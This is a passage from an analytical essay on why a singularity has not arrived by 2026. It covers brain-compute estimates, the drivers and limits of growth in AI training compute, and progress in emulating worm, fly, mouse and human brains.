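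### Running a mind and producing one

Training a program takes far more computing than running it. One of Carlsmith's examples is an image classifier that needs 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train. A machine that computes only as fast as a brain would need about thirty years to do the computing a brain does in its first thirty years.

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One of her reference points, or "anchors", was a human childhood and youth, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about a billion seconds comes to 10²⁴ operations. For another, evolution, she added up the activity of all nervous systems over roughly a billion years and got about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to figures in between and reached a median date of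 about 2050 for such a system.

The two anchors differ so much because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a machine may need extra training to make up for a worse start. GPT-4's training used about twenty times the lifetime figure and did not produce a machine that could do everything an adult can. But evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, so engineers should need far less computing than evolution's 10⁴¹.

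At its peak 16-bit speed, Colossus 2 could do 10²⁴ operations in about 11 minutes. A lifetime's learning would take it 18 hours if a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 42 years if a brain does 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Repeating evolution would take it about two trillion years.

The hardware explanation is therefore more convincing for learning than for running a mind. Roadrunner, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would have needed about thirty years to perform 10²⁴ operations, too long for any laboratory to wait before trying again with a better method. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could in principle have done them in a month. Until then, a lack of computing could have prevented a singularity even if a single machine had enough power to run a mind.

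Moravec pointed out in 1998 that engineers can copy a trained machine, so a laboratory could spend far more on training it than a single mind would justify.

### Whether the comparison means anything

Kurzweil's charts show computing power rising past an insect brain, a mouse brain and then a human brain. Piekniewski, in *Singularity missed*, objects that people argue about where to put brains on the curve but rarely ask whether they belong there. He adds that even if one accepts the comparison, the chart's predictions are at least 23 years late, beginning with the claim that $1,000 would buy the abilities of an insect.

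He is right that no single number of operations is equivalent to a brain. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head uses a great many neurons, but a chip does it in one operation. Recognising a face is easy for people, but programmers took decades to automate it. The number of operations assigned to a brain therefore depends on the task, which a chart with one point for each animal doesn't show.

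It still makes sense to ask how much computing would be enough. If somebody runs a program that does everything a brain does, the computer's speed is an upper limit on the requirement. The insect example also supports a different conclusion from Piekniewski's. At a million FLOP/s per neuron, a honeybee's roughly 950,000 neurons would require about 10¹² FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can provide. If $1,000 still doesn't buy the abilities of a bee, the most likely reason is that nobody has the right program.

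### What would settle the range

A working model of a small nervous system would help most with the biological question. Researchers could remove one detail after another until the simulated animal stopped behaving like the real one, which would show them which details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing simpler models against a highly detailed one in this way. The result might not hold for human neurons, but researchers could measure what can be left out instead of guessing.

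To test dendrites more directly, Beniaguev and colleagues suggested teaching a single living neuron to do something their network can do, such as recognise handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would show that one cell can do work that simple models of neurons cannot explain. A failure would be harder to interpret, because experimenters cannot yet control all of a neuron's synapses at once and might have taught it badly.

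An AI system that could do every mental task people can do would settle the practical question of how much computing is enough, without any neuroscience. If it ran on a thousand H100s, then 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would be enough, however much computing dendrites turn out to do.

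## How far AI progress depends on smaller transistors

By most estimates, the richest laboratories already have more computing power than a brain, and they acquired much of it while transistors were shrinking more and more slowly. The training compute of the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Transistor density will rise by about 7% a year at the pace TSMC has announced.

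### More chips and longer runs

Training compute depends on how fast each chip works, how many chips are used and how long they run. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each grew for the largest models released since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |

The three factors multiply, so each one's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. On this scale a fourfold increase counts twice as much as a twofold one, because it is two doublings. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Laboratories also learned to keep their chips busier, but this added only about 10% a year in the 22 models with data.

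Using more chips takes fast networks as well as money, because the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. Few systems had more than 10,000 AI chips in 2019, but by 2024 xAI's Colossus had 200,000, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Faster networks made that growth possible. Each year, the hardware cost of the leading systems rose 1.9-fold and their power use doubled.

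One can also divide the growth between money and price-performance. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and training compute grows about fivefold. Price-performance has been improving by 49% a year. Its shares are therefore

ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 0.40/0.92 = 44% of the growth in computing power sold

ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40/1.61 = 25% of the growth in training compute

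Given the uncertainty in the 49% figure, the first share could be anywhere from 34 to 55% and the second from 19 to 31%. Epoch AI's older estimate of 35% a year gives about a third for the first share and a fifth for the second.

Most of the rest comes from higher spending. For the computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold a year while each dollar buys 1.49 times as much as the year before, spending has to rise by 68% a year. That is close to the rate at which the big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending, which is 70% a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The cost of training a leading model rises faster, about 3.5-fold a year.

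Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 does 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 of 2016. Training compute now grows fivefold a year, so it rises 37-fold in ln 37 / ln 5 = 2.2 years. The gain per dollar from nine years of better chips therefore equals a little over two years of growth in training compute at the current rate.

### What makes a chip better

Even the share that comes from better chips is only partly due to smaller transistors. The GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 by Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. By Nvidia's specifications, the P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon, and the GB300 has 208 billion on two pieces totalling about 1,600 square millimetres. The GB300 therefore has about 14 times as many transistors, because it packs them 5 times as densely and uses 2.6 times as much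 silicon. The remaining factor of about 15 comes from getting more work out of each transistor.

Designers did this mainly by specialising. A general-purpose processor uses much of its circuitry and energy to fetch and decode instructions. AI chips now have tensor cores, units that multiply blocks of numbers with a single instruction. Designers also moved to shorter numbers. The circuit for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so halving the length makes room for about four times as many multipliers. A GB300 does about 15 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, six times its speed on 16-bit numbers.

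On a logarithmic scale, density accounts for about 31% of the 200-fold gain. If that share is typical, and faster chips supplied 27% of the growth in training compute, greater density supplied about 8%. This rough figure is probably too low, because smaller transistors also use less energy, and without that saving the extra multipliers would have overheated the chip. But even if shrinking were responsible for every improvement in chip speed, it would account for only 27% of the growth in training compute.

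The price of transistors mattered less than one might expect. A GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as a P100 did, after inflation, so the price per transistor fell only about 2.5-fold in nine years. Almost all the rest of the 37-fold gain came from design. (Both prices include memory and Nvidia's profit, so the cost of making a transistor may have fallen further.)

Other trends fit this account. Epoch AI found in its hardware database that the raw speed of AI chips rose by about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and number formats with fewer bits added further gains. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman put growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year and credited both better manufacturing and specialised design.

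Designers cannot keep improving chips indefinitely through lower precision and specialisation. Numbers that have gone from 16 bits to 4 can be halved only twice more, and a chip that is already mostly multipliers has little left to specialise. Transistor density will matter more when these gains run out.

In 2025, the supply of AI chips was limited by stacks of fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins them to the processor, rather than by advanced transistors. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor silicon. They could have taken more of that silicon from makers of phones and laptops, but they wouldn't have had the packaging capacity to use it.

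Memory also limits how fast finished chips can run AI models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a trillion-parameter model on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack must read all of them for every new piece of text it generates, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds at 576 terabytes a second. Faster arithmetic doesn't shorten this time, but the operator can use each read to serve more users, until arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users per rack. Better memory and networking can therefore raise output without faster arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

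### Better methods

Laboratories also get more from the computing they have. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a new method, or better training data, lets a model reach the same performance with less computing. Estimates of how fast it rises vary enormously:

| Source | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× (80% range 2–50×) |
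| MIRI | 16–60× |

The low estimate, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, comes from a study published in 2024. The high one comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of AI. It tracks the model that used the least computing to reach each level of ability. Epoch AI calls its own figure a best guess that might change from day to day. All of these estimates rely on incomplete data, because companies rarely publish how much computing they used.

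Chips account for a small part of AI progress even in modest estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 from hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms, for a total of about 11. Hardware contributes 17% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the falling price of a fixed level of AI performance and reports yearly gains of 1.3-fold from hardware and about threefold from algorithms. By the same measure, hardware's share is 19%.

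These sums assume that algorithms improve independently of computing power, which may be wrong. By one influential estimate, better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of that gain by removing improvements from a small modern model. Together, the improvements it tested had made the model less than ten times more efficient, and published results suggested that the untested ones would multiply that gain by less than ten.

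Gundlach and colleagues then trained two network designs at a range of sizes: the Transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By extending this trend to the largest models of 2023, they estimated that the switch to the Transformer had made training about 350 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text raised efficiency by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, and both helped laboratories with a lot of computing much more than those with little.

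If they are right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ones that yield larger gains as computing grows. Slower growth in computing would then slow the gains from algorithms too. But they extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM they trained, and a small error in the slope becomes a large one over that distance.

Results from a public contest for small models support the view that efficiency gains depend on scale. Entrants compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, calculates that efficiency at this size rose only about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. However, the contest fixes the training data, and Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the progress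 elsewhere. For example, a large model can write training text for a small one, which greatly reduces the computing the small model needs. Part of that saving is only apparent, because nobody counts the computing that trained the large model. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains depend on scale.

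Better methods have done more to help developers catch up with the best models than to improve the best models themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient, but the computing used to train the best models rose about 5,000-fold. The paper attributes 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to computing. This is good evidence that the most capable AI depends on computing, though most of that computing came from larger budgets. The main results come from one test of knowledge and reasoning, but a mathematics test gave similar results. The data end before most of the recent progress in mathematics.

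### When budgets stop growing

People who blame slowing chips can answer that laboratories have only postponed the problem by spending more, and that spending cannot keep multiplying. On this view, once budgets level off, computing power will grow only as fast as chips improve, and the loss of cheap ways to shrink transistors will have its full effect.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, explains why level budgets would hurt so much. A language model's loss *L* measures how badly it predicts text. As training compute *C* grows, the loss falls towards a floor *E*:

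*L* = *E* + *KC*^(−κ)

Here *K* and κ are constants that researchers measure. With κ = 0.063, the value in Lu's example, halving the distance to the floor takes 2^(1/0.063), or about 60,000, times as much computing. If computing grows fivefold a year, that takes about seven years. If it grew only through better price-performance, at 49% a year, that would take almost 28 years. The formula doesn't predict what a model can do at a given loss, but it shows that progress of this kind needs computing to keep multiplying.

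Several limits are close, and the first will probably be on the length of training runs. A laboratory that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a run of more than about nine months is likely to be a bad investment. Epoch AI expects training runs for the leading models to reach that length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless laboratories added chips faster.

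Chip supply has been tight for some time. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more. Epoch AI roughly estimates that demand for AI output may be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it grows 3.4-fold. Chips that are answering AI customers' questions cannot be used for training, though those customers' payments also help fund more chips.

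Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between ordering computing and using it. On the earlier trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but these delays push the date to about 2035.

The supply of electricity is harder to expand than the supply of chips. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of the leading chips improves by 40% a year. If the power supply stopped growing, computing capacity could grow no faster than that. So far the power supply is still growing. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest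 data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The most serious limit is money. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five big cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, draw on savings or find investors. Individual laboratories can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But if the two companies started with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadrupled their computing every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

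From then on, the laboratories' computing could quadruple each year only if the world's computing did too. With chips improving by 49% a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed the size of today's world economy in 2032. Growth at the present rate must therefore end within several years, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. On its dashboard, updated in November, Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030, which is possible only if enough spare capacity remains for the laboratories to take over.

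### How long a delay the slowdown explains

The reply is right about the future, but it concedes that money has made up for most of the slowdown until now. One can put a number on the part it did not make up for. If computing per dollar had doubled every year since 2005, as Kurzweil assumed, the same budgets would now buy 55 to 400 times as much. At fivefold growth a year, laboratories will make up that difference in

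ln 55 / ln 5 = 2.5 years to ln 400 / ln 5 = 3.7 years

But Kurzweil's rate was unusually fast. The shortfall is only threefold, or about eight months of growth, when measured against the earlier trend for personal computers.

Cheaper computing might also have started the AI boom sooner. AlexNet, which convinced many researchers in 2012 that neural networks worked, was trained on two gaming graphics cards. If computing per dollar had doubled every year from 2005, the same amount of computing would have cost as little in about 2009 as it did in 2012. If spending on training had then followed its actual course three years early, spending would now be about 38 times higher. Combined with a 400-fold advantage in computing per dollar, that gives 15,000 times as much training compute, or six years of growth. This estimate is generous, because the collection of photographs used to train AlexNet was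 first published in 2009.

So the slowdown accounts for a delay of between eight months and six years, depending on how fast one thinks chips should have improved. It can explain why the Singularity has not arrived by December 2026 only if the training compute that laboratories expect to have between 2027 and 2032 would be enough to cause it.

That answer holds only while spending grows quickly. If budgets froze and price-performance kept its present pace, making up a 400-fold shortfall would take 15 years instead of 3.7. The prospects for new computing would change just as much:

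| What keeps growing | Growth in training compute per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as since 2020 | 5× | 1.4 |
| Everything except the length of runs | 3.6× | 1.8 |
| Only computing per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 |
| Only computing per watt | 1.4× | 6.8 |
| Only transistor density | 1.07× | 34 |

The trend to watch is therefore the growth of spending on AI chips, now around 70% a year. If that growth fell below 49%, better chips would contribute more than half of the growth in computing power sold. If spending stopped growing after designers had run out of ways to specialise chips, AI developers would depend on smaller transistors about as much as the forecasters of the 1990s expected.

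## How far brain emulation has got, and whether a singularity needs it

More computing power is no use without a suitable program to run on it. Brain emulation could provide one by copying a brain, which already contains a working design for intelligence, whether or not anybody understands it. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, not even that of a worm with 302 neurons. If a singularity could come only through emulation, that alone would explain why it has not arrived.

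### Scan, model and computer

An emulation starts with a scan. Researchers chemically preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces neurons through them, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them.

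An emulation also needs a model of what each part does. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but little about how strong the connections are or how the receiving neurons respond. To find out, researchers record neurons in a living animal, or stimulate one neuron and watch the others. A computer then has to run the model, connected to a real or simulated body that supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

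*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Maximilian Schons, who led the report, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that large language models are, in a sense, brain simulators.

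### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, few enough to model on a consumer computer. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after a 15-year project in which they traced neurons by hand on printed images, and other groups have since made about ten more. Because connectomes and enough computing power are both available, the worm is a good test of what else brain emulation needs.

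The map did not show what the connections do. Most of the worm's neurons probably signal through gradual changes in voltage rather than all-or-nothing spikes, so a model has to include how each one responds across a range of voltages. Researchers can measure this precisely with an electrode, but only in one or a few cells at a time, and only after dissecting and immobilising the worm.

Some signals between neurons do not follow the connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the connectome, because neurons also release substances that reach cells they have no synapse with. Many of these are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules. The worm makes more than 300 kinds, and no simulation of the worm includes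 them yet.

Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, so activity recorded in one may not fit the wiring of the other. The best recordings cover only about half of the neurons at once.

The existing models reflect these gaps. OpenWorm, an open collaboration launched in 2011, produced a virtual worm that crawls, but its body sends no sensory signals back to the neurons. BAAIWorm (2024) added this feedback. It models 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its makers checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings. They adjusted the synapses until the whole network's activity resembled that of real worms, so the resemblance is partly built in.

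Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the worms' biology. The networks predicted brain activity for up to about 20 seconds, and with one design, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. Predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Such a network is a simulation rather than an emulation, but its steady improvement with more data suggests that the worm's brain activity is predictable and that researchers have too little data.

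### The fruit fly

An adult fruit fly's brain contains about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of one with more than 50 million synapses, which had taken 33 person-years of proofreading. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

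*w* = *s* × *n* × *W*

Here *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, taken from the scan. The sign *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. Software determines the sign by predicting which chemical the neuron releases. *W* is a single number for the whole brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold.

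Shiu and colleagues had to fit only *W*. They set it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. Then they switched neurons on and off in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct.

That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. Predicting what happens when a particular neuron is missing is also a harder test than imitating normal behaviour. But most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming. The model's neurons don't fire until something stimulates them, and it leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn.

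In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in which Shiu owns shares, showed a virtual fly with a body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that more than 125,000 model neurons drive several behaviours in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly more modestly, as a work in progress. The virtual fly builds on the 2024 map, which leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The nerve cord controls the legs and wings, so something other than measured wiring had to turn the brain's signals into steps.

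In June 2026 a team led by Harvard and Princeton supplied the missing part by publishing a connectome of both the brain and the nerve cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that the map revealed that local circuits near the body parts involved often control behaviour without a central command from the brain. In September Google publicised a map of a male fly's 166,000 neurons, made with the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Within days programmers had simulated flies parking cars and playing the video game Doom, according to Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026).

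Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these demonstrations work and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies." Mineault found that most of them do not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title played a rhythm game, but its maker had trained it on a single track, and it made little use of what it saw.

Lifelike movement in a virtual animal can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the trained network. A virtual animal's behaviour is therefore good evidence for a brain model only if the link between brain and body also comes from measurements.

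### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. This volume is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain and contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive. Data on both wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare, and researchers can use them to test whether a neuron's connections predict what it does. Software did most of the tracing, though, and by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the neurons.

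The Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions covered much more of the brain by building a model without a full scan. They simulated the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The wiring came from databases of cell types and connections, so the model represents a typical mouse cortex rather than that of an individual mouse. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called it a "technical milestone", which is fair, because it showed that a supercomputer can run such a model, though it did not show that the model works as a mouse's cortex does.

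An earlier model from the Allen Institute shows how hard that question is. The model, published in 2020, simulated a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, and its firing rates and responses to moving stripes matched recordings from mice. Three years later, researchers compared it with a different measurement, the pattern of electric current across the layers of the cortex. The model did not match that pattern until they changed its connection strengths and added feedback from other areas. Many combinations of settings can produce the same firing rates, so a model can match one set of recordings even when its settings are wrong.

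### Networks the size of a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and researchers have already run networks of that size. The Digital Twin Brain, a model that Zanichelli and colleagues review, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that Germany's Jülich Research Centre has shown its JUPITER supercomputer can run a network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

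The size of these networks is little evidence of how closely they resemble a brain, because nobody has mapped the connections of a whole human brain. The largest human brain sample scanned in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. The Digital Twin Brain took its wiring from brain images made up of cubes 3 millimetres wide. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 44,000 such cubes, with an average of two million neurons in each. Researchers can estimate from the images how likely two cubes are to be connected, but they can't tell which neurons connect to which, so the program filled in trillions of connections at random.

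If someone kept every neuron in a working brain but shuffled the connections within each cube, the neuron count and the large-scale images would stay the same, but the person's memories and skills would presumably be gone. The Digital Twin Brain's activity correlated at 0.75 with brain scans across the cortex, but its makers had tuned the model to those scans. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, whom Tangermann quotes, says researchers can simulate something the size of a brain but not the brain itself.

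### Measurements are the bottleneck

| Animal | Neurons | Computer for a fairly simple model | Connections mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Consumer computer | All | About 50% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | One graphics chip | All | Whole brain, but not every cell separately |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small cluster | 0.2% | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | Very large AI cluster | Less than 0.0001% | Hundreds of cells |

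A shortage of computing power cannot explain why nobody has emulated a worm or a fly. Even if simulating each neuron required its own deep network, running at 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a fly's brain would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which three H100 chips can supply. If each human neuron needed as much, computing power could still become an obstacle to emulating a human brain.

Scanning is expensive but getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a full mouse connectome would cost over $7 billion and take up to 17 years. Schons, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks $100 million and five years might be enough. His estimate relies on three new methods: swelling the tissue so that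 light microscopes can resolve it, labelling neurons with distinctive combinations of proteins, and proofreading with AI.

Nobody has yet used these methods together on a whole mouse brain. If they work at that price, mapping a human brain, which has about 2,700 times the volume, would cost around $270 billion. The world now spends about that much on AI infrastructure in a few months. Money would then be a much smaller obstacle than it looked in 2023.

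Recording activity is harder because brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible. To emulate a mammal, researchers would therefore have to predict what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can do reliably yet. In a review, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues also consider measurement a bigger barrier than computing power, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

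The zebrafish may provide the first good test of such predictions. Each larva is nearly transparent and has about 100,000 neurons in its brain. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons about once a second in a single fish, and are mapping that fish's connectome. If a model built from the wiring could predict the recordings, the same approach might work for animals whose brains are too large to record.

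Some projects plan to collect human data without waiting for that result. Stanford scientists intend to spend five years gathering data to train a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) questions whether the project is feasible or useful.

None of these results suggests a barrier in principle to brain emulation, but they could hardly have revealed one. The clearest sign would be a model that failed even though researchers had measured everything that might matter, and nobody has measured all of that for any animal. The fly model succeeded with such simple neurons, which is mild evidence against a barrier. Progress has been slow, but fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so the slow pace is weak evidence for a barrier.

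### Chalmers's argument and other routes

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, used brain emulation to argue that machines will reach human-level intelligence:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

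By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and his "defeaters" include disasters and a decision not to go ahead. His argument treats emulation as sufficient for human-level AI, but that doesn't make it necessary. Chalmers also argued, without relying on emulation, that since evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, engineers ought to be able to produce it too.

Emulation may not be enough for a singularity. Chalmers pointed out that getting from human-level to superhuman machines takes an extendible method, one that yields more intelligence as people improve it. Improving an emulation only makes it a closer copy of the same person. Emulated researchers could still run faster than people, work in thousands of copies or experiment on their own brains, and might start an intelligence explosion that way, but they would be looking for a better design, like any other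 AI researchers.

Neither Good's argument nor Vinge's requires a machine that works like a human brain, so the lack of a brain emulation explains the lack of a singularity only if every practical route to a singularity depends on copying a brain.

### Whether machines need what brains have

A weaker claim is harder to dismiss. Even if machines don't need to copy anyone's brain, they might still need processes that brains have and today's AI lacks.

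The best candidate is continual learning. A brain changes its synapses as it gains experience, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it carries lessons from one session to the next mainly as text. Researchers may never write down much of what they learn, such as a sense of which approaches are hopeless. If so, AI should be good at short tasks but get stuck on long projects.

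The proofs of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this claim. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly longer than Claude could process at once, so the project must have kept its intermediate results in files. Files work especially well in mathematics because a computer can check every line, which lets later sessions safely build on earlier ones. Results in AI research are harder to check this way and depend more on judgement, so continual learning may matter more there.

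Emulation would not automatically solve this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term changes in synapses out of their computing estimates, and note that an emulation without these changes could not form new memories. To include them, researchers would have to measure how synapses change in a living brain, which is even harder than recording its activity.

Another argument is that intelligence needs a body. Tuthill argues that animal intelligence emerges from interactions between the nervous system and the body, and the local circuits in the fly's nerve cord fit that view. People may likewise understand words such as "heavy" and "inside" through years of handling objects, whereas a language model learns them only from text.

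A machine that does AI research can still act on its surroundings and learn from the results, because those surroundings consist largely of code, data and experiments on computers. Some of its understanding may come from the bodily experience of the people whose writing it learned from, but that is a problem only where the writing leaves out something the task requires, as it might in a laboratory or a chip factory. Machines there would need sensors and robot arms, but not necessarily a brain's way of controlling them. In 2025 researchers trained an artificial neural network to make a virtual fly walk and fly without using a connectome.

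Brains also learn from much less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of ten, whereas Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), some 150,000 times as many. In mathematics and programming, a machine can make up for this by generating problems and checking its own answers. That is harder in fields where one experiment takes months. But this is a reason to seek better learning algorithms, which people might find without emulating a brain.

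Brain emulation may well arrive after superhuman AI and partly because of it. Schons expects the first human brain to run on a computer within decades rather than years, while many forecasts for AI are shorter. AI is already speeding up the work: Google's proofreading system PATHFINDER reportedly raised output 84-fold on high-quality images. Schons hoped that emulation would help make advanced AI safer, but is now less sure because AI is moving so fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also examines that hope, treating emulation as a possible safeguard during the arrival of superintelligence rather than as its cause.

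## Whether AI could improve itself rapidly on fixed hardware

AI that speeds up the mapping of brains can also speed up research on AI, and this may not require new chips. Better software lets the same data centre run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which then write even better software. If this loop is enough to drive an intelligence explosion, neither the end of Moore's law nor a freeze in spending can prevent one. But if each discovery takes a bigger experiment than the last, the loop will stall once laboratories stop adding computers.

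### When AI supplies the researchers

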